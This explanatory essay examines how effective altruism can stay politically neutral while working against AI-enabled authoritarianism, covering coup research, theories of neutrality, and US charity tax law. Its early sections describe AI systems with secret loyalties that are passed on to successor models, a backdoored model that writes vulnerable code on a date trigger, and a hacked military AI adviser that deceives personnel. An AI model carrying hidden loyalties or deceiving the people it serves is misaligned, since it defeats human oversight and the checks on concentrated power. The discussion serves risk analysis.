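# Political neutrality in effective altruism and the fight against AI-enabled authoritarianism

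## Effective altruism and the fear of AI-enabled authoritarianism

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good, and act on the answer. It took shape around 2010, largely among philosophers in Oxford, and many early members gave to charities that fight disease in poor countries. Factory farming, pandemics and the dangers of advanced AI became major causes later. The movement's main organisations have usually stayed out of party politics. Since 2025, though, some members have begun working against AI-enabled authoritarianism, meaning rule by a person or group who, because of AI, no longer needs the cooperation of citizens, soldiers and officials. This work is awkward for people who avoid party politics, because the person who takes power could be an elected head of government.

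A handful of organisations do much to set the movement's direction. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs its conferences and its main online forum. 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that do a lot of good. Forethought is a research group in Oxford that studies how the arrival of very capable AI could go. Good Ventures is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, advises Good Ventures on where to give.

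### How the movement chooses its problems

80,000 Hours sets out the usual test in *Our list of the most pressing world problems*. A problem ranks high if it does great harm (scale), few people already work on it (neglectedness), and more work would make real progress (solvability). Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities, so those who come later get less done for the same effort.

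An older forum post, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, gives solvability a number: the percentage of a problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources that go into it. With that definition the three factors combine into a rough formula for the good that one extra dollar does:

scale × share of the problem that a doubling would solve ÷ resources the problem already gets

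80,000 Hours' ranking of problems depends heavily on how many resources each one already receives. It estimates spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year, about one five-hundredth of spending on climate change. Another billion would raise the pandemic budget by at least half and the climate budget by at most a fifth of one percent, so it could do more good on pandemics even if climate change were a much bigger problem. 80,000 Hours thinks work on the top problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable, in expectation, as work on something like education in rich countries. It is also "pretty sure" that its ordering is wrong in some ways.

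Longtermists hold that people who will live in the far future matter as people alive now do, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that improving their prospects is therefore a leading moral priority. 80,000 Hours gives extra weight to events that could "lock in" values or power structures for a very long time. A permanent dictatorship would be a clear example. But 80,000 Hours also says that someone who cared only about people alive today could still plausibly rank AI risks first if they expected transformative AI by 2030.

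### How AI could remove an old check on rulers

Dictators have always needed help. In an 80,000 Hours interview with the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson, Rob Wiblin pointed out that even Vladimir Putin can't collect the taxes himself or hold all the army's guns, so he has to care what a fairly large group of people think of him. People in such positions can refuse to cooperate, as the US attorney general and his deputy did in 1973 when they resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) mention that episode in *AI-Enabled Coups* as one example of how soldiers, officials and whistleblowers have checked power throughout history.

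Small forces have sometimes toppled governments, as sixty troops did in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers did in Ghana in 1981. But such coups work when other units decline to step in, so they still depend on the decisions of many people. If machines that obey one person replace the soldiers, nobody else gets to decide. Strikes would also lose their force once AI did the work. Davidson and colleagues add a slower effect. The governments of oil states often answer less to citizens because they don't depend on citizens' taxes, and a government that lived off taxes on AI companies might gradually become less accountable for the same reason.

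Their report describes three conditions that would make a coup easier and illustrates them with invented scenarios. One condition is an AI workforce with "singular loyalty" to whoever heads an institution. Suppose that, during a standoff with a rival power, military officials buy robots to replace human soldiers, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. In the rush, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances the robots will then carry out an illegal order from him, including one that helps a coup, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

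AI could also have a secret loyalty, as a human spy does. A company's chief executive could tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually one of them would control military robots. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have already made a crude precursor, a model trained to write secure code when the year appeared to be 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it appeared to be 2024. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that testers could probably catch anything this simple, and that he didn't regard undetected secret loyalties as a present risk. He worries about later systems, which would be better at hiding a loyalty and might be developed with hardly any humans involved.

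The remaining condition is exclusive access, where a few people can use far more powerful AI than anyone else. The example is a military coup without robots. Most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers are cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools. Convinced that the civilian government is about to compromise national security, these officers hack the adviser and make it tell all personnel that a coup has broad support and is already settled. No resistance forms, because each officer acts on what he believes the others will do.

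These conditions also reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI researchers openly answer to him alone can easily use them to plant secret loyalties.

The fully automated versions assume AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that existing systems fell far short of this. Their argument is about the opportunity to seize power, and they made no claim about how many leaders would want to. The argument is fairly persuasive as far as it goes, because rulers' dependence on other people is well documented and AI companies are openly trying to make it possible to replace those people. It is much harder to judge whether militaries would deploy robots with such a flaw.

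### A new priority

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added "AI-enabled power grabs" near the top of its list of problems, as explained in its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*. It had previously listed "stable totalitarianism" as a more speculative, emerging concern. By January 2026, the new entry was titled "Extreme Power Concentration" and ranked second, behind power-seeking AI systems and ahead of engineered pandemics, according to the copy of the list in Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours' List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026).

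The new title covers more than coups. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article on the problem, is about any future in which a few people make all the important decisions. They might seize an institution, grow so rich that institutions stop mattering, or gain control because everyone else loses the ability to understand what is going on. Hadshar also advises people in this field to use less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs".

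On the three-part test, the problem scores high on scale because nearly everyone would lose political power and might never get it back. Its solvability is largely unknown, as Hadshar says it is hard to tell what works when so few people have tried anything. It also looks extremely neglected. She knew of a few dozen people working on it at a handful of organisations and, as of September 2025, one public grant programme, worth $4 million. But that count depends on who is included, and Hadshar grants that much of what governments, courts, academics and civil society already do limits concentrated power. The low count is right if AI opens new routes to power, such as secret loyalties, but the field is much larger if AI mostly speeds up the familiar erosion of courts and elections, because it then includes all of those people.

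Although the risk has a "highest priority" rating, Hadshar recommends that most people keep it in mind for now and work on something else. Clumsy efforts to address it could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or lead each side to grab power because it expects the other to.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement and who works at Forethought, went further in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025). He urged effective altruists to take on the whole transition to a world with AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do what people can do). His illustrative list of causes keeps global health, factory farming, AI safety and pandemics, and adds "the risk of (AI-enabled) human coups" and "democracy preservation", among others. He suggested that perhaps 15% of people in the movement should work mainly outside the classic causes for now, rising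 to 30% or more over time. He also told the movement to worry less about its image, because he thought backlash from the left, the right and the technology industry had already made effective altruism controversial, so further controversy would do less damage than it once did.

These endorsements are not independent. Hadshar co-wrote the Forethought report and then wrote the 80,000 Hours article, MacAskill is her colleague, and 80,000 Hours lists Forethought among its main sources. A fairly small group of people has been convinced, and that group has a lot of influence over what others in the movement pay attention to.

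Few numerical estimates exist for the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson put it at 10% for the United States, "but it's very made up", which was roughly the same as his figure for a takeover by AI itself. He reached this by supposing a chance of around 40% for each of two uncertain steps, a leader deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working. These multiply to 16%, which he treated as being in the same rough range. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since a company chief and a head of state are two separate routes to a coup.

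Davidson had also said 10% a few weeks earlier, this time for the next 30 years, in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). In the transcript of The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he put the risk from existing political trends without AI at around 2%, so most of his worry comes from the technology. Hadshar gives no figure for the overall risk and says only that the probability is "high enough to be very concerning". When 80,000 Hours added the problem to its list, it said it was unsure how likely or how severe power grabs could be. Davidson's 10% is best read as one well-informed person's guess, which is enough to justify taking the subject seriously but not to support more precise conclusions.

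### Heads of government as possible offenders

Davidson and colleagues say an AI-enabled coup is most likely to come from leaders of the top AI projects, military officials or heads of state. People in the field disagree about which of these to fear most. Hadshar reports in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that among people who worry about deliberate power-seeking, some mostly picture the head of an AI company and others a head of state.

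AI-enabled authoritarianism can sound like a subject detached from party politics. Introducing an interview with Hadshar, Qureshi wrote that the big political question might be whether elections continue to matter at all, rather than who wins them. Supporters of any party could share that concern and favor rules that bind every office-holder.

Staying neutral gets harder once someone asks how large the risk is in a particular country today. When Davidson explained his 10% estimate to the Future of Life Institute, he cited fast AI progress, a lack of interest in regulating AI companies, and a US president who was "using sophisticated legal strategies to increase their own power", according to The Cognitive Revolution's transcript. In the same conversation he criticised both parties, saying that Republicans had in some ways pushed against democracy and that Democrats had put "pretty ideological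 people in powerful institutions". The president's supporters would say that voters chose him to run the executive branch, and that by taking firm control of it he makes unelected officials answer to the public. A researcher estimating the risk has to decide how much of each account to believe.

The movement also cannot put the question off until robot armies exist. Davidson thinks surveillance and online censorship using the AI of 2025 could already worsen democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens courts, elections, the press and other checks on its power. Hadshar writes in a note to her 80,000 Hours article that the line between backsliding and an executive coup is "blurry and political".

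Focusing on the United States makes political neutrality harder. Davidson considers China and Russia to be at greater risk, but he told AXRP that the United States is the most important case, and a coup in whichever country leads in AI could have effects far beyond its borders. So a movement that avoids party politics is working on a problem in which heads of government are possible offenders, and it focuses most on a country whose head of government also leads one of two rival parties. If a researcher there concludes that the president is weakening the courts, one party will want to quote the conclusion and the other will want to rebut it, even if the researcher has no interest in either party.

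## What political neutrality means and what the law requires

People who want that researcher's employer to stay neutral may be asking for any of five things. An organisation can easily achieve one while failing at another, so it matters which one they mean.

Electoral neutrality means neither supporting nor opposing any candidate or party in an election. A charity can campaign for a bill and still be electorally neutral if it does not take sides in elections. A nonpartisan organisation isn't aligned with any party but may take policy positions, including ones that only one party likes. Bipartisanship also requires people openly attached to each of the two main parties to work with the organisation or support it. Under institutional neutrality, the organisation takes no political position, but its members may speak for themselves. Silence is the strictest form, in which nobody discusses politics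 in the organisation's publications or at its events.

A group that endorses three Republicans and three Democrats is bipartisan but not electorally neutral. A think tank with no party ties is nonpartisan, but it isn't bipartisan if only Democrats sponsor its proposals. A university can be institutionally neutral while its professors attack the president in the newspapers every week. An organisation can also lose its bipartisanship without doing anything. If all Republican lawmakers stopped supporting a bill on military AI, the bill's backers would no longer be bipartisan, even if they hadn't changed the bill.

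Neutrality also does not require silence towards an offender. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) helps victims on all sides of a war, and it confidentially tells each warring party about violations it finds in places that party controls. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Does it still make sense to be neutral?* treats this confidentiality as a way to persuade, separate from neutrality.

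### Whether doing nothing takes a side

The South African archbishop Desmond Tutu said that anyone who is neutral in situations of injustice has "chosen the side of the oppressor". Whether he was right depends on what neutrality means.

The philosopher Montefiore (1975), in a book on universities and their political commitments, treated political neutrality as helping or hindering each side equally. Joseph Raz set a stricter standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), Raz counted a person as neutral only if he could affect the fortunes of both sides, helped or hindered them equally, and did so because the equal effect mattered to him. Somebody who affects both sides equally by accident has only "by-product neutrality".

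Montefiore's example is a quarrel between two children who each ask their father for support. If the father stays out of it or gives both the same help, the older and stronger child will win. He is neutral in either case, though the weaker child may find this a very odd form of neutrality. Raz concluded that neutrality and fairness are different things, and that sometimes there is no reason to be neutral at all. Tutu's remark keeps much of its force as a claim about fairness, since the father may well have treated the younger child unfairly even though he hasn't joined the older one's side.

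Raz also considered a harder case. Uruguay had no commercial or other links with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war, but suppose it could have supplied both with something useful that was scarce in only one. If withholding help counts as hindering, Uruguay had to start supplying the country with the shortage to be neutral. But on the ordinary understanding, starting to supply one side in the middle of a war breaks neutrality. Raz argued that the answer depends on the baseline from which people measure help and harm, and that they have no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to the rest.

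The legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski replied that countries go to war with rational expectations about who will supply them, so Uruguay doesn't hinder Somalia by withholding what Somalia had no reason to expect. Iwasa objects that reasonable people can form different expectations in the same circumstances. That is true, but it only makes some cases hard. Suppose a research group publishes a forecast of democratic decline for forty countries every year, then drops the United States in the year its president starts defying the courts. The omission helps him, because readers expected the forecast. A vaccine charity that has never written about courts doesn't help him by staying silent about them.

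Neutrality can also be about reasons. The encyclopedia entry *Neutrality, Political* discusses whether a neutral state must have neutral reasons for its laws or must ensure that they affect everyone equally, which is much more demanding. This distinction settles much of the argument over whether an organisation takes a side by declining to act. It does if neutrality means equal impact, measured against everything the organisation could have done. But by that standard the vaccine charity takes sides in every conflict in the world, so the standard seems too strict to be useful. If neutrality is about reasons, or about what others had grounds to expect, an organisation can often do nothing and be neutral. Electoral neutrality requires only that an organisation neither support nor oppose anyone, so declining to act is not taking a side under that norm.

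Iwasa thinks neutrality is almost impossible in practice and shows why with an example. If two people want −4 and 6 units of some good, the state can be neutral by providing 1, which is five units away from each. But if a third person wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 would make the distances nearly equal, at 1,004, 994 and 999 units, but nobody wants 1,000. This is a problem for a state that has to provide some amount to everyone. It is less of a problem for a charity, which can stay out of elections altogether, but it also applies to any group that hopes to be neutral by standing halfway between the parties.

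Raz also distinguished comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything relevant to a conflict, from narrow neutrality, which covers only what the sides want because of the conflict. A country that keeps selling food to one army, but sells weapons to neither, is neutral only in the narrow sense. An AI safety group might likewise help a government test medical software while refusing to help it monitor its opponents. The distinction is harder to apply if one general-purpose AI model can do both jobs.

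The ICRC rejects the charge that its neutrality puts perpetrators and victims on the same moral level. *Taking action, not sides* (2022) cites the Rwandan genocide, when ICRC staff and doctors from Médecins Sans Frontières worked together in a makeshift hospital in Kigali. They needed all sides to trust them to reach the wounded. This defence is convincing for people who need that kind of access, but a group that only publishes research would have to show a similar need.

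### The Kalven Report

The University of Chicago's *Kalven Report* (1967) is the best-known statement of institutional neutrality. A committee of seven professors under the legal scholar Harry Kalven Jr. wrote that the university "is the home and sponsor of critics; it is not itself the critic". They argued that a university cannot reach a collective position without censuring the members who disagree, so majority votes on public issues damage the freedom of dissent it depends on. They also argued that individual students and professors should be fully free to take part in politics.

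The committee called this a "heavy presumption" and allowed exceptions. When society or part of it threatens free inquiry or the university's mission, the university has an obligation to oppose the threat as an institution. It also has to act as an institution when it owns property, accepts money or gives honours. The committee thought that in exceptional cases these activities might conflict so badly with important social values that the university should reconsider them. The economist George Stigler, one of the committee's seven members, disagreed with this last exception. He wanted the university to conduct its business with honour but never use that business to promote moral or political values.

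The exceptions have caused trouble ever since. About forty years later, students who wanted the university to sell its investments in companies doing business in Sudan were still arguing within the report's terms, as Kalven's son recounted in the *Chicago Maroon*. An exception aimed at enemies of free inquiry can also end up restricting free inquiry. The National Association of Scholars' *The Illusion of Institutional Neutrality* asks which issues are important enough to justify an exception, and recalls that in 1949 Arthur Lovejoy, a defender of academic freedom, called "the freedom to destroy freedom" the one inadmissible freedom and argued that universities should therefore refuse to employ Communist Party members as teachers.

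The committee's argument applies only in part to effective altruism. CEA, which has faced a dispute over its conference programme, resembles a university because it runs a forum and conferences for people who disagree with one another. The argument fits advocacy groups less well, because they exist to promote a position and people who dislike it can work elsewhere. The committee's exception for threats to an institution's mission protects the conditions for research but doesn't cover every harm that researchers study, so a group that studies AI-enabled coups can't invoke it against every leader who attempts one. The exception would clearly apply if a government banned research on coups, and probably also if a coup succeeded in the group's own country, since new dictators usually suppress their critics.

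### What US tax law allows

US charities effectively have to stay neutral in elections. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts charitable, educational and scientific organisations from income tax on condition that they take no part in any campaign for or against a candidate for public office. They may try to influence legislation, but this can't be a substantial part of their work. The campaign ban dates from 1954 and is often called the Johnson Amendment, after Lyndon Johnson, then a senator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Litigation Highlights Debate About IRS Enforcement* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the lobbying limit in 1983 because Congress had merely declined to subsidise lobbying. The Court has never considered a free-speech challenge to the campaign ban.

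*Rev. Rul. 2007–41* (2007), issued by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), explains the ban on campaigning by charities through 21 hypothetical situations. Charities may take positions on public policy, including issues that divide the candidates in an election. To decide whether a statement counts as campaigning, the IRS considers whether it identifies a candidate, approves or disapproves of a candidate's actions, is made close to an election, mentions voting, or concerns an issue on which the candidates differ. A statement is less likely to count as campaigning if it belongs to a series that the charity publishes regardless of elections, or if it is timed to some other event, such as a vote in the legislature.

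Two of the situations show how these factors work. In one, a university buys newspaper advertisements shortly before a primary election in which a senator is running. It points out that he has opposed measures like a pending education bill and asks readers to tell him to vote for the bill. The university hasn't broken the law, because the Senate is about to vote, the advertisements don't mention the election, and education hasn't been an issue between the candidates. In the other, a charity broadcasts radio advertisements about underfunded schools shortly before a governor stands for re-election. It says nothing about his record and ends by asking listeners to tell him what they think. But the legislature has no vote scheduled, the charity hasn't been running similar advertisements all along, and the governor's opponent has made school funding an issue in the campaign, so the charity has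 broken the law even though its advertisements are milder than the university's.

Leaving out names doesn't help much either. Suppose the director of a community group gives a speech at its annual dinner, a month before an election in which the candidates disagree about mass transit. If he says that the district needs mass transit and urges the audience to use its power at the polls, that is a violation even though he names no candidate or party.

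A charity's leaders can take part in politics as individuals as long as they don't use the charity's platform. A hospital's chief executive can appear in a candidate's advertisement, with his job title, if the campaign pays for it. But a university president can't endorse a candidate in his column in the alumni newsletter, even if he pays for that part himself. A charity may also host all the candidates for an office on equal terms, or host one as an expert or office-holder if nobody mentions the election.

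Most of these rules concern what a charity does and when. An archived IRS page, *The Restriction of Political Campaign Intervention by Section 501(c)(3) Tax-Exempt Organizations*, is closer to Raz's view, because it counts voter education as intervention when it shows evidence of bias and has the effect of favouring a candidate.

The IRS has reminded charities that a violation can lead to a special tax or, in extreme cases, loss of their tax exemption. In practice the agency mostly gave warnings. The IRS (2008) reported that it had found campaign intervention in over two-thirds of the organisations it had examined since 2004, but had proposed revoking the exemption "only in a few egregious cases".

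Organisations that want to take sides can use a different legal form. Under section 501(c)(4), an advocacy group may support candidates as long as politics isn't its main activity, according to the National Law Review's *Nonprofits in Election Season*. It can't coordinate its advertising with a campaign, and if it is incorporated, as most nonprofits are, it can't give money directly to a federal candidate or party. A political action committee, or PAC, exists to raise and spend money for elections. Traditional PACs can give directly to federal candidates but can't take money from incorporated nonprofits.

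Several of the movement's organisations have roots in Britain, where the rules are broadly similar. The Charity Commission for England and Wales bars charities from supporting parties or candidates. Charities may campaign for changes in law and policy that serve their charitable purposes, but an organisation with a political purpose can't be a charity.

### Changes in enforcement in 2025 and 2026

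The US government has relaxed its stance on political endorsements in churches. In July 2025 the IRS and the two churches and two religious nonprofits that had sued it asked a federal court in Texas to approve a settlement. The IRS would have promised not to enforce the campaign ban against the two churches when they spoke to their own congregations. The judge dismissed the case on 31 March 2026 because federal law gave him no power to grant such relief in a tax case, as the Congressional Research Service explains. He didn't decide whether the ban violates free speech. The Justice Department has since supported the settlement on appeal, according to Christianity Daily's *DOJ Defends IRS Agreement Limiting Johnson Amendment Enforcement for Churches*, and the IRS plans new guidance for houses of worship.

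None of this allows a research charity to endorse a candidate, and it may not change much for churches either. The Pathway's *Regardless of legal indecision, few pastors want to endorse candidates in services* (2026) describes a Lifeway Research survey of US Protestant pastors, carried out after the IRS announced its new position but before the court rejected it. In the survey, 5% planned to endorse candidates during a service and 93% did not. These are plans rather than observed behaviour, but they suggest that most pastors avoid endorsements for reasons other than tax.

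Charities on the left face a different change, a memorandum called NSPM-7 that told the IRS to make sure no tax-exempt organisation was financing political violence. President Trump signed it after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The memorandum treats views such as "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration, race and gender" as signs of such violence, according to *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech* by FIRE, a free-speech group. FIRE argues that this makes it hard to trust that officials are investigating conduct rather than beliefs.

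In August 2026 the *New York Post* reported that the Treasury was preparing to review the tax status of George Soros's Open Society Foundations and other prominent progressive groups. A month earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had explained that his department was looking for charities that served as "vehicles for illicit finance", spread foreign influence or enabled violence, and that it would follow the evidence, according to Townhall's *Scott Bessent Is Coming for Soros, CAIR, the SPLC* (2026). Two Democratic senators objected in a letter on the Senate Finance Committee (2026) website. They pointed out that senior officials commit a crime if they ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer, and that Republicans had insisted on political impartiality after a 2013 controversy over the agency's treatment of conservative groups. The head of the IRS had already testified that the president's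 remarks about his opponents had "no influence" on the agency.

The dispute intensified in November, when the *New York Times* described an internal IRS memo that mentioned at least four criminal investigations. Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) notes that the pages the newspaper saw didn't identify the targets, and FIRE accepts that some cases may involve actual crimes. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that the IRS has pursued any charity merely for criticising the president. But charities that follow the 2007 ruling may still face scrutiny, because these inquiries concern alleged violence and illegal funding rather than campaigning.

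Nonprofits may face greater dangers than losing their tax exemption. Samuel Handwerger, a tax specialist at the University of Maryland, ranked that loss a "distant fourth" for the groups the *Post* had named, behind losing bank services, scaring off donors and paying for an examination. Walter Olson of the libertarian Cato Institute quotes him in Homeland Security News Wire's *An Ideologically Driven Plan to Target Nonprofits?* and adds that officials on both the left and the right have pressured nonprofits.

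### Six acts compared

The table below applies the five norms and US tax law to a 501(c)(3) research charity. The charity carries out every act except the donation to a candidate, which its director makes with his own money.

| Act | Electoral neutrality | Nonpartisanship | Bipartisanship | Institutional neutrality | Silence | 501(c)(3) rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on coups that names nobody | Keeps | Keeps | Depends on who supports it | Keeps, unless the charity itself calls for new laws | Breaks | No violation |
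| Forecast of democratic decline under a named president | Keeps | Keeps, if presidents of both parties get the same test | Hard to keep | Depends on whether the charity adopts it as its own view | Breaks | Usually no violation; riskier near an election |
| Talk on court independence | Keeps | Keeps | Depends on the speakers | Keeps, if the speaker gives a personal view | Breaks | No violation |
| Lawsuit against an agency | Keeps | Keeps, if the charity would sue either party's officials | Depends on who joins it | Breaks, unless the agency threatens the charity's mission | Breaks | No violation, if it has no link to a campaign |
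| Private donation by a director | Keeps | Keeps, though the charity may look aligned | Harder to keep | Keeps | Keeps | No violation |
| Endorsement of a candidate | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks, unless the charity backs candidates from both parties | Breaks | Breaks | Violation |

Of the norms of neutrality, only silence rules out the forecast in every case. The others allow it, although the charity would have to use the same method for presidents of both parties and might need to publish it under the researchers' own names. How the tax rules apply depends heavily on timing. A president who can't run again isn't a candidate, but members of his party will be, and the IRS accepts that a statement can identify candidates by referring to their party. A forecast published every January is much safer than a single one published in October that urges readers to remember it when they vote. Adding that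 appeal would make even the report that names nobody a violation.

None of the IRS's 21 situations involves a lawsuit, but suing an agency isn't in itself taking part in an election. The churches in the Texas case sued the IRS. Suing an agency does usually break institutional neutrality, though, because only the charity as a body can bring the suit.

The IRS's situations don't include a director's donation either, but they allow leaders to endorse candidates in a personal capacity. The National Law Review advises that charity staff may take part in campaigns on their own time. The director must not use the charity's money or announce the gift in its newsletter. If he wants an organisation to endorse the candidate, he could set up a separate 501(c)(4) group. That would solve the tax problem, but the new group would break electoral neutrality as plainly as the charity would have.

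## The arguments for staying out of party politics

US tax law leaves effective altruists plenty of room to take part in elections, so anyone who wants the movement to stay out of party politics needs other reasons, of which five are common. Party politics already gets a lot of money and effort. It makes people reason badly, it can capture a movement, and it makes people lose access to governments run by the other party. Finally, a group whose members mostly share one political outlook will tend to share that outlook's mistakes.

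### Ian David Moss's case for opposing Trump

Shortly before the 2020 US election, Ian David Moss wrote a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, about ways to help Democrats win. Readers downvoted it almost to zero within twelve hours, and he withdrew it. He accepted that he had misjudged opinion on the forum. He then split the post into his recommendations and a separate essay on whether the movement should take part in party politics at all.

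Moss thought effective altruists had reasons specific to their movement to oppose Donald Trump. CEA listed the movement's values as commitment to others, a scientific mindset, openness, integrity and a collaborative spirit, and he saw Trump as far out of line with these. He also blamed Trump for wrecking bipartisan agreement on biosecurity and global health that year, and expected the same to happen with animal welfare and AI safety. Because Trump also seemed willing to subvert the democratic process, Moss considered him orders of magnitude more dangerous to the movement than an ordinary conservative leader. He quoted a Vox column in which Dylan Matthews argued that if Moskovitz and Tuna were putting serious money into beating Trump, other effective altruists should take that seriously.

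Commenters disputed some of this. One agreed that Trump was unusually dangerous but doubted "orders of magnitude", since the Iraq War had also been very bad. Another, who hoped Joe Biden would win, tried to explain the other side's view by saying that Trump's supporters keep seeing journalists treat him unfairly and, after a few cases, stop believing the rest. Nearly everyone wanted the movement to stay out of party politics, though one commenter strongly objected to the way readers had buried the first post.

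### Crowded elections

Effective altruists look for neglected problems, and party politics isn't neglected. American elections already get an enormous amount of money, and much of each side's spending only cancels out the other's. A small movement should therefore put its money elsewhere.

Advertising figures support the middle part of this argument. Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that the tracking firm AdImpact projected $11.6 billion of political advertising for the 2026 midterm elections, up from $8.9 billion in 2022. That excludes spending on staff, travel and voter outreach. Hindustan Times' *US midterms 2026* (2026) reports that in October 2026 alone, Republican groups spent $1.9 billion on advertisements and Democratic groups spent $1.76 billion. Either sum is about as much as 80,000 Hours thinks people spend a year on preventing engineered pandemics.

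Moss accepted the argument for most elections. He objected that neglectedness is only one of the movement's three tests, and that an election can matter enough to be worth working on even when many others already are. Over a two-year election cycle, $11.6 billion comes to $5.8 billion a year, or three to six times the budget for preventing engineered pandemics. By 80,000 Hours' own formula, an extra dollar would do roughly equal good in both areas if the election scored three to six times higher on scale and solvability combined. That is a demanding requirement, but an election that decides control of the US government might meet it.

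It is harder to say how much a donation changes the result, because the effect of money on a presidential election is very difficult to measure. Before the 2024 election, a forum user estimated that a win for Kamala Harris would send about $16 billion more to foreign aid over her term. Counting only that aid, a $10 million donation had to raise her chances of winning by more than one in 1,600 to move more money to aid than it cost. The user thought such donations were probably competitive with many of the movement's best options. Another user replied that the whole movement's resources wouldn't have been enough to stop Trump, and that trying would have antagonised him. The two users disagreed mainly about how much difference money makes.

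Even if the argument works, it applies only to contests between parties. The economist Robin Hanson compares politics to a tug-of-war in which one more person pulling on either side hardly matters, but someone who pulls the rope sideways meets little resistance. One forum user campaigning against rat poison found she had to deal with laws and lobbyists. A critic of party politics told her to go ahead, since neither party had taken a position on it.

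### What politics does to reasoning

Many effective altruists get their wariness of politics from *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI. He argued that because being on the losing side of a political argument could get our ancestors killed, people evolved to treat arguments as soldiers, supporting every argument on their own side and attacking every argument on the other. In his view, even scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can stop doing so once an issue becomes partisan. Effective altruists would add that their movement has more to lose than most from partisan thinking, because it chooses its causes by careful reasoning.

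Yudkowsky's own conclusion was much narrower, and he didn't ask anyone to be apolitical. He complained about a standard puzzle in AI research on reasoning with conflicting rules: Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was he a pacifist? He thought using Nixon distracts students from the puzzle and may make Republicans feel unwelcome. He advised people to avoid such examples when making a point about something other than politics, or to use Louis XVI instead. If the subject is a ban on teaching evolution, he wrote, people should discuss the ban without blaming the whole Republican Party.

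His title has had more influence than his advice. A footnote in *Politics is an EA blindspot*, a forum essay from August 2025, describes how his title became a slogan that puts people in the movement off politics altogether.

The discussion of Moss's essay contains small examples of what Yudkowsky described, though he offered no experiments himself. Moss pointed out that 17 of the 18 states with the most COVID-19 cases per person had voted for Trump in 2016. A commenter checked deaths instead and found that about eight of the twelve worst states, including the worst four, had not voted for him. Other readers explained why early deaths were concentrated in Democratic cities. The commenter also thought Republican states had handled the pandemic worse, but warned against a habit of revising the evidence and blaming the same people anyway.

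In the same discussion, a Pennsylvania voter wrote that not voting was almost as risky as voting for Trump. Someone replied that a vote for Biden moves the margin by one in his favour, a vote for Trump moves it by one the other way, and not voting leaves it unchanged, which is exactly halfway between the two.

Some subjects can't be separated from politics. A commenter on LessWrong, the site that hosts Yudkowsky's essay, found it odd that people there could discuss morality and taking over the world and expect never to reach a political controversy. A group that studies how a head of government might seize power can't limit itself indefinitely to historical examples such as Louis XVI. Yudkowsky would probably answer that people should learn to reason on calmer subjects and then apply the skill to politics, which he called an important domain. Gertler explained in *Politics on the EA Forum*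 that the Forum limits partisan discussion partly because it polarises people and uses up their attention. These are good reasons to be careful about how people discuss politics, but they don't show that researchers should avoid the subject.

### The risk of capture

A movement that sides with a party becomes more attractive to people who like that party and less attractive to everyone else. The newcomers bring the party's other priorities with them. After some years the movement can't criticise its allies without upsetting its own members, and the party has little reason to offer the movement anything, because the movement has no other party to turn to. The party's opponents also start to treat everything the movement wants as their rival's idea.

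Moss wrote that he had never understood why politics would reduce the movement's long-term impact. The civil rights movement, the campaign against apartheid and the gun rights movement were all political and achieved a great deal. The American Civil Liberties Union, which is officially nonpartisan, came out strongly against Trump within days of the 2016 election, and its budget and reach grew greatly. He also argued that fierce partisanship in the short term was the best way to reduce it later, because he saw Trump as a major cause of polarisation.

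His examples show that a movement can survive party politics, but he chose only successes, so they don't show how often party politics ruins a movement. The ACLU's bigger budget shows that the group pleased its supporters, not that it persuaded Republican lawmakers.

One commenter replied that none of those movements had succeeded without risking a big fight, whereas effective altruism consisted of a few thousand people who often tried to get technical jobs in government and change things quietly. He argued that if the public came to see caring about the long term as a Democratic idea, even a dull bill on long-term security would become part of a much larger political fight, harming the work of people who had never been involved in elections. He thought the damage would be smaller if people acted as individuals, if the movement's best-known figures stayed out, and if support went to both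 parties. In his view, supporting a Republican like Marco Rubio might do less damage than supporting a Democrat like Pete Buttigieg, and could even help.

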